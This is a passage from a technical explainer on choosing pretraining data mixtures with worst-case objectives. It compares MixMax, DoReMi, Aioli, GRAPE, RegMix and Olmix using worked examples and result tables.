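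5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the proportions settle, then train a new model on the mixture or combine the proxies with these weights.

With perfect proxies, each group's gradient is its loss under the current mixture minus 1, and subtracting the 1 doesn't affect the update. MixMax takes these losses from an estimate of the best possible model for the current proportions, whereas Group DRO takes them from a network that is still training. Training all the proxies takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data.

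Thudi and Maddison tested the method on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Each trial had three chains with random transition probabilities and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the sequences were one to ten tokens long. Each chain had 800 training sequences and 200 test sequences of every length. For the proxies, they trained tiny two-layer transformers on 600 of the 800 sequences, and they used the other 200 to choose the proportions in ten steps.

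Because the true chains were known, Thudi and Maddison could calculate the best possible model for any proportions and its loss on the worst chain. They compared MixMax with equal proportions, DoReMi and Group DRO over 15 trials at each of five levels of similarity between the chains. The MixMax proportions gave the lowest worst-chain loss at every level, and their advantage was larger when the chains were less similar. Their loss was also close to the result with the true probabilities in place of the proxies. Group DRO's average weights did about as well as equal proportions. Group DRO is meant to produce a trained model, but that model also did worse than the three proxies combined with MixMax weights.

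The comparison is somewhat unfair to DoReMi, which minimises the excess loss over a reference model, while the test measured raw log loss. Thudi and Maddison also chose every method's settings by its loss on the test data.

They then applied MixMax to XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for five of their twelve tasks. The last column comes from training a separate model on each group.

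| Task and groups | Equal weights | MixMax | Separate models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income from one feature, by race | 53.7% | 53.7% | 60.0% |
| Income from one feature, by sex | 56.5% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Income from all features, by sex | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.2% |
| Photograph labels from five features, by age | 53.8% | 57.0% | 63.4% |
| Photograph labels from ten features, by age | 62.5% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

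MixMax closed between a quarter and two fifths of the gap to the separate models on three of these tasks. It closed none of the gap for income by race, although that gap was just as large as the one for income by sex. With all the features, there was almost nothing to gain over equal weights.

A worst-case solution can be correct but useless. In one of Thudi and Maddison's examples, two groups share the same inputs but have exactly opposite label probabilities, and MixMax produces a classifier that guesses at random. Conflicts between groups are usually milder in language modeling, because the first words of a text often show which group it belongs to.

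### Excess loss and channel capacity

With raw log loss, MixMax chooses the mixture with the highest entropy, so it favours news over reviews for the reasons given earlier. Subtracting each group's own entropy corrects this. The quantity to maximise becomes

H(mixture) − sum over groups of w(g) × H(g)

This is the mutual information between the group and the text, which measures how much a text reveals, on average, about the group it came from. It is still concave in the proportions.

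Information theorists solved the same problem long ago for data compression. Suppose a program has to compress text from one of K known sources without being told which. Text with probability q(x) under a model compresses to about −log₂ q(x) bits, so choosing a code amounts to choosing a language model. The extra length compared with the right source's own code is the redundancy, which on average equals the KL divergence from the source to the model. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, present the redundancy-capacity theorem, which they credit first to Robert Gallager:

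minimum over q of [maximum over g of KL(g ‖ q)] = maximum over w of the mutual information between group and text

The right-hand side has the form of a channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel can carry. Here the message is the identity of the group and the received signal is the text. The best model is the mixture of the groups with the maximising weights. Considering only mixtures is enough, because for any other model, some mixture of the groups does at least as well on every group.

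Feder and Merhav (1998) point out in *Hierarchical Universal Coding* that, at the best weights, every group with a positive weight has the same excess loss. They also show that, for any c, the groups on which another model does better than a given mixture by more than c nats per text have a total weight of at most e^(−c). With ten equally weighted groups, no model can be more than 0.69 nats better than the mixture on more than five of them.

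If the groups have no text in common, the group can always be identified from the text, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the group label. This entropy is highest when all K groups have equal weights. Each group then has the excess loss of log K mentioned earlier, the prior penalty at w = 1/K. Merhav and Feder note that nearly the same holds for any sources that can be reliably told apart.

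Overlap between groups reduces the excess loss and can make equal weights wrong. Suppose two of three groups contain the same kind of text, as two sources of web pages might, and the third shares nothing with them. The best weights are 0.5 for the pair together and 0.5 for the third group, which give every group an excess of 0.69 nats. Equal weights would give the third group an excess of 1.10 nats and the pair 0.41.

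### The reviews and news, solved

The running example has an exact solution if reviews and news never overlap and the model can match any mixture of the two exactly. When reviews get weight w in training, the excess loss per sentence is log(1/w) on reviews and log(1/(1 − w)) on news.

Topic CVaR lets the adversary raise the share of reviews from 0.1 to at most 0.1/α. For any share p that the adversary picks, the best model copies that mixture and has an average excess of

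−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, so the adversary moves as close to 0.5 as α allows. The weight on reviews is then the smaller of 0.1/α and 0.5.

| α | Weight on reviews | Excess on reviews (nats per sentence) | Excess on news (nats per sentence) | Average excess on the original corpus (nats per sentence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
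| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Lowering α improves the model on reviews but makes it worse on news, and the loss on news rises quickly. Moving from α = 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats per review and raises it by only 0.12 per news sentence. The average on the original corpus rises by less than 0.04. Lowering α further to 0.2 cuts the loss on reviews by another 0.92 nats but adds 0.47 on news, and the average rises by 0.33. If most of the text in use will still be news, a moderate α is a much better choice than a small one.

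Below α = 0.2, the solution no longer changes, because in this idealised case both groups have an excess of 0.69, and so does every mixture of them, including reviews alone. The minimum that Oren and colleagues set for α is therefore less restrictive than it seemed.

Sampling reviews and news equally gives exactly this solution without an adversary, and it can come close even when the groups overlap. Suppose half of all reviews read exactly like news and the other half could never be news. The best weight on reviews is then 0.4, which gives an excess of 0.22 nats on both groups. Equal sampling gives 0.14 on reviews and 0.29 on news, so its worst excess is 0.07 above the optimum. The corpus proportions would give 0.83 on reviews.

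Equal sampling depends heavily on how the text is divided into groups. If we split the news into nine topics of equal size that share no text, reviews become one group of ten. The best proportion for each group is then 0.1, the same as in the original corpus. Maximum likelihood is therefore already worst-case optimal, and reviews gain nothing, because each news topic is now compared with its own specialist and also has an excess of 2.30 nats. Feder and Merhav analyse two-stage mixtures, which divide the weight first among broad classes and then within each. Giving half the weight to reviews and half to the nine news topics together would lower the excess on reviews to 0.69 nats but raise it to 2.89 on each news topic.

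### Why the proportions remain hard to find

Theorem 1 guarantees that suitable proportions exist, but calculating them from the theorem requires the gradients at the worst-case solution, and the developer is still trying to find that solution. If a model fits its training data so well that every group's gradient is zero, any proportions satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't help the developer choose among them.

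MixMax gives a procedure for choosing the proportions, but it needs a good model of every group. Rare groups have the least text to train one on, and errors in these proxy models carry over into the proportions. According to Merhav and Feder, the weights that reach capacity are hard to compute in general, even when the sources are known exactly.

The exact solutions also assume a model that can fit anything. For such a model, the proportions affect only the prior penalty, which hardly matters on long documents. Any large effect of the proportions on long documents must therefore come from limited parameters, training time or data, none of which appear in the capacity formula.

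For a limited model, the right proportions depend on how strongly each group's loss responds to training, as the one-parameter example showed. They can change with the size of the model, the list of groups and the constants r(g). Słowik and Bottou therefore reject the idea of a single training set that is robust for every worst-case problem, though each problem may have its own suitable mixture.

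## Setting pretraining data proportions

No formula gives the right data proportions for a model with limited parameters and training time, so developers look for them by experiment. Trying many mixtures on the full-sized model would take far too much compute, so most methods use experiments on small models to set the proportions for the large one. DoReMi did this with a worst-case objective in 2023.

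### DoReMi step by step

Xie and colleagues wanted a mixture that works well on every domain, without tuning it on particular benchmarks. (A domain is a group in the sense used so far, here a source such as Wikipedia or GitHub.) Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on the corpus's default proportions. In the main experiment it had 280 million parameters and trained for 200,000 steps, as many as the final model.
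2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with Group DRO. Every batch draws equally from all domains. For each token, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's, and replace negative differences with zero. Average the results within each domain, raise the weights of domains with a high average, and update the proxy on the weighted losses.
3. Average the weights over all steps of the proxy's training.
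4. Discard the proxy, draw a new training set with the averaged weights as data proportions, and train the large model on it by ordinary maximum likelihood.

The worst-case objective affects the large model only through a short list of proportions, which makes the method easy to add to an existing training setup. But the proportions depend on how long the proxy model trains. Some domains had very high weights at first and lost them within 50,000 steps. Because the proportions are averages of the weights over the whole run, a shorter run would have given those domains larger shares.

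For a final model with 8 billion parameters, the two small models added 8% to the training compute. That fraction shrinks for larger final models if the proxy stays the same size. However, the proxy can't start training until the reference model is finished, and both train for as many steps as the final model.

### Results on The Pile

The main tests used The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of 22 domains. Its compilers chose the default proportions by judgement. Xie and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on the default proportions and on the proportions produced by four proxy models of different sizes. Log losses are in nats per token, and accuracy is the average over five tasks, mostly question answering.

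| Proportions | Average log loss | Log loss on the worst domain | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 1.64 | 1.71 | 20.0% |
| DoReMi, 70-million proxy | 1.53 | 1.63 | 21.1% |
| DoReMi, 150-million proxy | 1.52 | 1.56 | 22.5% |
| DoReMi, 280-million proxy | 1.40 | 1.46 | 26.6% |
| DoReMi, 1-billion proxy | 1.54 | 1.58 | 22.4% |

All four sets of proportions lowered the loss on each of the 22 domains. The best-known result comes from the proportions found with the 280-million-parameter proxy. They raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and the model trained with them reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The proportions from the other three proxies raised accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

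With the default proportions, the losses on all the domains are oddly close together, between 1.58 and 1.71, although the domains include source code, emails, novels and arithmetic exercises. Other studies find much larger differences between such texts, and Xie and colleagues don't comment on the narrow range. This makes the losses on individual domains somewhat harder to trust than the accuracy scores.

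Proxies of different sizes also chose very different proportions:

| Domain | Default | 280-million proxy | 1-billion proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
| arXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
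| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| The eight smallest domains together | 3.9% | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the search has several local optima. The last row matters most for rare text. The 280-million-parameter proxy raised the share of each of the eight domains that had less than 1% of the default mixture, as one would hope from a worst-case objective. The larger proxy raised the share of only five of them and lowered the other three, so the combined share of the eight rose much less. How strongly DoReMi favours small groups therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of proxy size.

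### Proxies that lost to ordinary training

The proxy is a language model trained on the worst-case objective, so its losses measure how well that objective works when used directly for training. Xie and colleagues compared it with ordinary models of the same size. The table gives average log loss over the 22 domains.

| Parameters | Ordinary training, default proportions | Ordinary training, DoReMi proportions | Proxy |
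| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 280 million | 2.32 | 2.13 | 2.27 |
| 510 million | 2.08 | 2.06 | 2.18 |
| 760 million | 1.97 | 1.94 | 2.10 |
| 1 billion | 1.87 | 1.83 | 2.02 |

The smallest proxy did better than ordinary training on 19 of the 22 domains, but the three larger proxies did worse than ordinary training on all 22. At a billion parameters, the proxy's loss on its worst domain was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for the ordinary model, so worst-case training failed even to reduce the worst-domain loss.

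Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that the proxy reweights losses while the final model resamples data. The billion-parameter proxy gave OpenWebText2 an average weight of 33%, but only 4.5% of its training text came from there, so it multiplied those gradients by about seven on average. The final model instead trains on about seven times as much text from OpenWebText2.

The failed proxy still produced useful proportions. An ordinary billion-parameter model trained on them improved on 19 domains and reached the default model's accuracy more than twice as fast. But the proxy never got close to a worst-case solution, so its proportions are very unlikely to be the ones such a solution would give. It is safer to treat DoReMi as a heuristic that often finds good mixtures. Its gains in log loss were much smaller in models with 510 million to a billion parameters (0.02 to 0.04 nats) than in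 those with 280 million or 8 billion.

### How every domain can improve at once

Using the 280-million-parameter proxy cut arXiv's share of the training data by a factor of 29, yet the large model's loss on arXiv papers fell from 1.64 to 1.38 nats per token. A model that matched its training mixture perfectly could not improve this way, because a smaller share can only increase the prior penalty. But over 1,024 tokens, a factor of 29 adds at most about 0.003 nats per token, so the effects of limited training can easily outweigh it.

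Xie and colleagues construct a small example in which reweighting helps everywhere. There are three domains and three possible tokens. The model estimates each domain's token probabilities separately, starting from a guess that all tokens are equally likely, which counts as much as one sample. With n samples from a domain, the expected squared error is

(n × H + Δ) / (n + 1)²

where H is larger the more varied the domain's tokens are, and Δ is the squared distance between the initial guess and the truth. DoReMi put 39%, 61% and 0% of 500 samples on the three domains. Working out the errors from the formula gives:

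| Token probabilities | Samples if equal | Error × 100,000 | Samples with DoReMi | Error × 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 167 | 2.4 | 195 | 1.7 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 167 | 273 | 305 | 150 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 167 | 394 | 0 | 0 |

The third domain needs no samples because the initial guess is already correct, and samples would only add noise. No real text is like that, so the example proves that improvement on every domain is possible but does little to explain why it happened on The Pile.

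For real text, Xie and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that very predictable domains need few examples and very unpredictable ones gain little from more, so replacing some of both with text of medium difficulty can help the model with everything else. Transfer between domains must explain much of the gain on arXiv papers, since the model trained on far fewer of them. It still trained on nearly 400 million tokens of them, which was probably enough to learn their formatting, whereas the models that did so badly on arXiv papers in Paloma trained only on filtered web pages.

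### The worst-case goal or poor defaults?

If the loss falls on every domain, the average loss falls too, under any weighting of the domains. The default mixture was therefore not the best training mixture even for a test set with the default proportions. DoReMi's mixture would also have beaten the default on average loss, so the result is no evidence that training had to target the worst domain.

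Several results suggest that the defaults were simply poor. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, from July 2026, billion-parameter models trained on the 17 domains of The Pile that are still available. They averaged 45.8% on 13 tasks with the default proportions and 47.9% with DoReMi's. Training on Pile-CC alone gave 47.8%. So nearly all of DoReMi's gain on these tasks was available just by training on web pages and dropping the other 16 domains, which is the opposite of protecting rare text. (This also shows how little average task accuracy reveals about rare text.)

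On the dataset for Google's GLaM model, Xie and colleagues used uniform sampling as the baseline, and the first round of DoReMi brought no clear gain in accuracy over it. A second round, with a new reference model trained on the first round's proportions, did about as well as proportions that GLaM's developers had tuned on downstream tasks, even though DoReMi doesn't use those tasks. But the second round gave news only a 2% share, down from 10% after the first, so a worst-case objective over domains doesn't guarantee any domain a substantial share.

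The measure of the worst case matters. When Xie and colleagues used raw log loss instead of excess loss to choose proportions for a 280-million-parameter model, its average loss was 2.62, compared with 2.32 for the default and 2.13 for DoReMi. It did worse than the default on all 22 domains. Excess loss evidently helps identify where more training would be useful.

Uniform sampling on The Pile would separate these explanations better. It would give the eight smallest domains 36% of the training text, far more than either DoReMi mixture did, but the two web domains only 9%. This would probably help rare text more and downstream accuracy less.

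### DoReMi against uniform sampling

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared DoReMi and their own method, also called Aioli, with uniform sampling on SlimPajama, the seven-source corpus from the topic experiments. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources. The table gives the perplexity averaged over the groups in each combination, and the change from uniform sampling for each method.

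| Sources | Uniform sampling | DoReMi | Aioli |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi was slightly better than uniform sampling in three cases and worse in the other three, two of them by a wide margin. None of the earlier methods in the comparison beat uniform sampling in every case, although some used the equivalent of ten extra training runs to find their proportions.

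DoReMi minimises the worst excess loss across groups, whereas the test scored average perplexity. This difference explains why DoReMi might not have the best average, but not why it would do worse than uniform sampling. The reference model in this experiment was trained with uniform sampling, so its excess loss is zero on every group by definition. A model that solved the worst-case problem would therefore do no worse than the reference on any group, and so no worse on average. If DoReMi's average perplexity is higher, it must do worse on at least one group, which means it has not solved the worst-case problem.

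A stronger objection is that the runs were small. Those with two or three sources used about 80 million tokens and those with all seven used about 650 million, while the models in the DoReMi experiments trained on roughly 100 billion. With so little training, noise in the losses probably affects the proportions more.

#### Transfer between groups

The *Aioli* paper also offers an explanation for the failures. It describes several methods by how they predict the effect of the next stretch of training:

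next loss on group i = current loss on group i − sum over groups j of A(i, j) × w(j)

Here A(i, j) is how much training on group j helps with group i. When fitted to real training runs, this formula predicted the losses well. DoReMi's update corresponds to a table A whose entries are all zero except A(i, i), the effect of each group on itself, which is proportional to that group's excess loss. The update therefore leaves out any help that web text might give with Wikipedia, and it assumes that the groups furthest behind the reference also improve fastest with more data.

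To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues compared the tables implied by three methods, including DoReMi, with the fitted ones. Methods whose tables were closer to the fitted ones tended to do better relative to uniform sampling, and closeness accounted for about half of the variation. Aioli measures the table during training. It trains for short periods on text almost entirely from one group at a time, records how the loss changes on all groups, and shifts the proportions towards the groups that help most overall. This beat uniform sampling in all six cases, but only by about 1%. Because the method optimises the average loss, a group whose text helps few others could still end up with a small share.

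### GRAPE and the worst target task

GRAPE, the method that Fan and colleagues published in May 2025, applies the worst case to the tasks a model should be good at rather than to its training sources. It adjusts the weights of both during the main training run. Every 100 steps it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of each task's loss, divided by the current loss, and compare it with the direction in which training is moving the model.
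2. Raise the weights of tasks whose gradients agree least with that direction, because these are improving most slowly.
3. Raise the proportions of sources whose gradients agree best with those of the slow tasks.

With six tasks and seven sources, the extra gradients add about 15% to the computation and 25% to peak memory.

Fan and colleagues trained models on the clustered corpus ClimbLab and used six reasoning benchmarks as targets. DoGE, an earlier method, also matches gradients but gives all tasks the same weight.

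| Average accuracy | 125 million parameters | 0.7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform sampling | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| RegMix | 41.0% | not tested |
| DoGE | 42.5% | 48.7% |
| GRAPE | 44.2% | 49.6% |

The larger GRAPE model reached the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 40% fewer tokens. The comparison with DoGE is more informative because it nearly isolates the effect of GRAPE's worst-case objective. At 0.7 billion parameters, DoGE did worse than uniform sampling on three of the six tasks, by up to 2.6 points, while GRAPE matched or beat uniform sampling on all six. Focusing on the tasks that improved most slowly seems to have spread the gains more evenly. Both methods use the benchmarks' validation data during training, which gives them an advantage over uniform sampling.

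A second experiment is closer to the problem of rare text. The sources were Wikipedia articles in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian. The targets were Turkish, Danish, Catalan, Polish, Romanian, Portuguese, Dutch and Ukrainian, none of which had any training text. Fan and colleagues call these eight languages low-resource, although several have plenty of text online. GRAPE reached a lower log loss than uniform sampling and DoGE on all eight, and Fan and colleagues report that it sped up learning by at least 60%. RegMix improved results on four of the languages, including Catalan and Polish, but worsened them on Dutch and Danish.

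The proportions changed sensibly, with Russian gaining weight while Ukrainian and Polish were behind, and Italian gaining weight when Romanian was. This setting goes beyond subpopulation shift because the target text is missing from the corpus. The method works only to the extent that some source resembles the target, and the developer still needs a sample of every target language to compute its gradients. DoReMi needs no such sample, but the experiments didn't include it as a baseline, so they don't show which worst-case method is better.

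### Predicting the best mixture by regression

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose the data proportions before training a large model, instead of adjusting them during training. They trained 512 models with a million parameters each on different random mixtures of The Pile, and fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss from its proportions. The regression can predict the loss for a million more mixtures in seconds. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and used the result to train the large model. The small models can all train at the same time, and together they needed about 2% of the compute for a single model with a billion parameters.

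RegMix assumes that data mixtures rank in the same order for small and large models. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models, each with a billion parameters, on mixtures they had not used to fit the regression. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They report that RegMix matches or exceeds DoReMi with a tenth of the compute.

The regression's target was loss on Pile-CC, because low loss on web text correlated with good downstream results. In the July 2026 comparison, the resulting mixture was 87% Pile-CC and scored 48.2%, slightly above DoReMi's 47.9%. But it would be a poor choice for someone who needs the model to predict emails or chat logs.

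Regression doesn't have to serve an average or a single target, however. A common choice is to predict the loss on each group i with

L(i) = c(i) + a(i) × exp(sum over groups j of t(i, j) × w(j))

where c, a and t are fitted numbers. Suppose that reviews have an excess of 0.5 × exp(−3w) nats above their lowest possible loss, where w is their share, and news has 0.3 × exp(−(1 − w)). (These numbers are invented.) The smallest average of the two excesses, 0.14, comes from giving reviews 65%, which leaves reviews at 0.07 and news at 0.21. The smallest worst case comes from giving them 38%, where both groups have 0.16. Once someone has fitted the functions, switching from the average to the worst case takes no further training.

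#### Where the predictions fail

The ranking of mixtures can change with scale. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* shows cases in which it reverses with ten times as much data. In a test with only GitHub and the Enron emails, RegMix scored 33.2%, well below the default proportions at 37.7%. DoReMi scored 38.2% and ByDoRe, the paper's Bayesian method, 38.4%. Repetition may have contributed to RegMix's low score. The Enron emails take up less than 2 gigabytes, so a mixture that suits a small model trained briefly could repeat them many times in a large model's training.

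In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested the design choices in such methods with final models of a billion parameters. Rankings from models with a million parameters correlated at only 0.73 with those from the final models, compared with about 0.9 for models with 15 million or more. They also found that the "million-parameter" models in RegMix's public code are closer to 15 million, which may explain why RegMix reported such good predictions. The number of small models needed grew in proportion to the number of groups, and three per group plus three more was enough.

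A limit on repetition also caps each group's share of the training data. If a group has N tokens and the final model will train on R tokens, the group's share may not exceed k × N / R, where k is the maximum number of times the model may train on the same text. With k = 4, a group with enough text for 1% of training can have at most a 4% share. This cap keeps the model from memorising text from small groups, but it also limits how much reweighting can help them, so the remaining option is to collect more text.

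Model merging is a newer way to save compute, because it avoids training a separate small model on each mixture. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) trains the main model on equal proportions for the first fifth of the run, then merges versions of it specialised in different domains. It fits the same kind of regression to 20 of these merged models and uses the predicted mixture for the rest of the run.

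### What developers use

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, gives the clearest public account of recent practice. The developers used proxy models with 30 million parameters to fit a separate regression for each benchmark task, then chose the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss. They applied this method to sources, web topics and programming languages, and updated only part of the mixture when new data arrived late.

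*Olmix* describes the method in more detail. Chen and colleagues chose regression over DoReMi because it is simpler to implement and because earlier analysis, including the *Aioli* paper, found weaknesses in DoReMi-style updates. In their largest test, with 64 domains, the best mixture matched the performance of proportional sampling in a third of the training steps. But they optimized the mixture for average performance on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, and an objective like this gives a rare kind of text more weight only if it helps with the tasks. When they relaxed the limit on repeating data, the share of software text rose and that of literature fell. Literature had apparently received its share mainly because there was not enough software text.

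*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that many developers of large models compare mixtures by training mid-sized models on plenty of text, because very small proxy models are unreliable for harder skills such as mathematics and code. Few research groups can afford experiments of this size.

According to the April 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, uniform and proportional sampling are still strong baselines and the usual starting point, even though learned mixtures often beat them. Proportions learned with a proxy tend to transfer poorly to a new model or a new set of domains. The survey also finds no standard way of evaluating mixtures, which helps explain why DoReMi's reported results range from strong to weak.

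Developers have long used temperature sampling to set the proportions of languages in training data. A higher temperature τ favours small languages more strongly. The survey lists values of τ between 1.43 and 3.33 for well-known multilingual models. If one language has 1% of the text and another has the rest, τ = 1.43 raises the smaller language's share to about 4%, and τ = 3.33 raises it to about 20%. The developers of mmBERT increased τ in stages from 1.43 to 3.33, so small languages gained weight late in training. Li and colleagues did the reverse in translation, favouring the small language first.

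Worst-case objectives are also used after pretraining. The survey describes AutoMixAlign, which trains a specialist for each domain and then tunes the main model on human preferences, giving more weight to domains where the main model lags furthest behind the specialist. Using specialists for comparison is close to the baseline that Słowik and Bottou recommended, and it takes much less compute at this stage because the datasets are far smaller than in pretraining.
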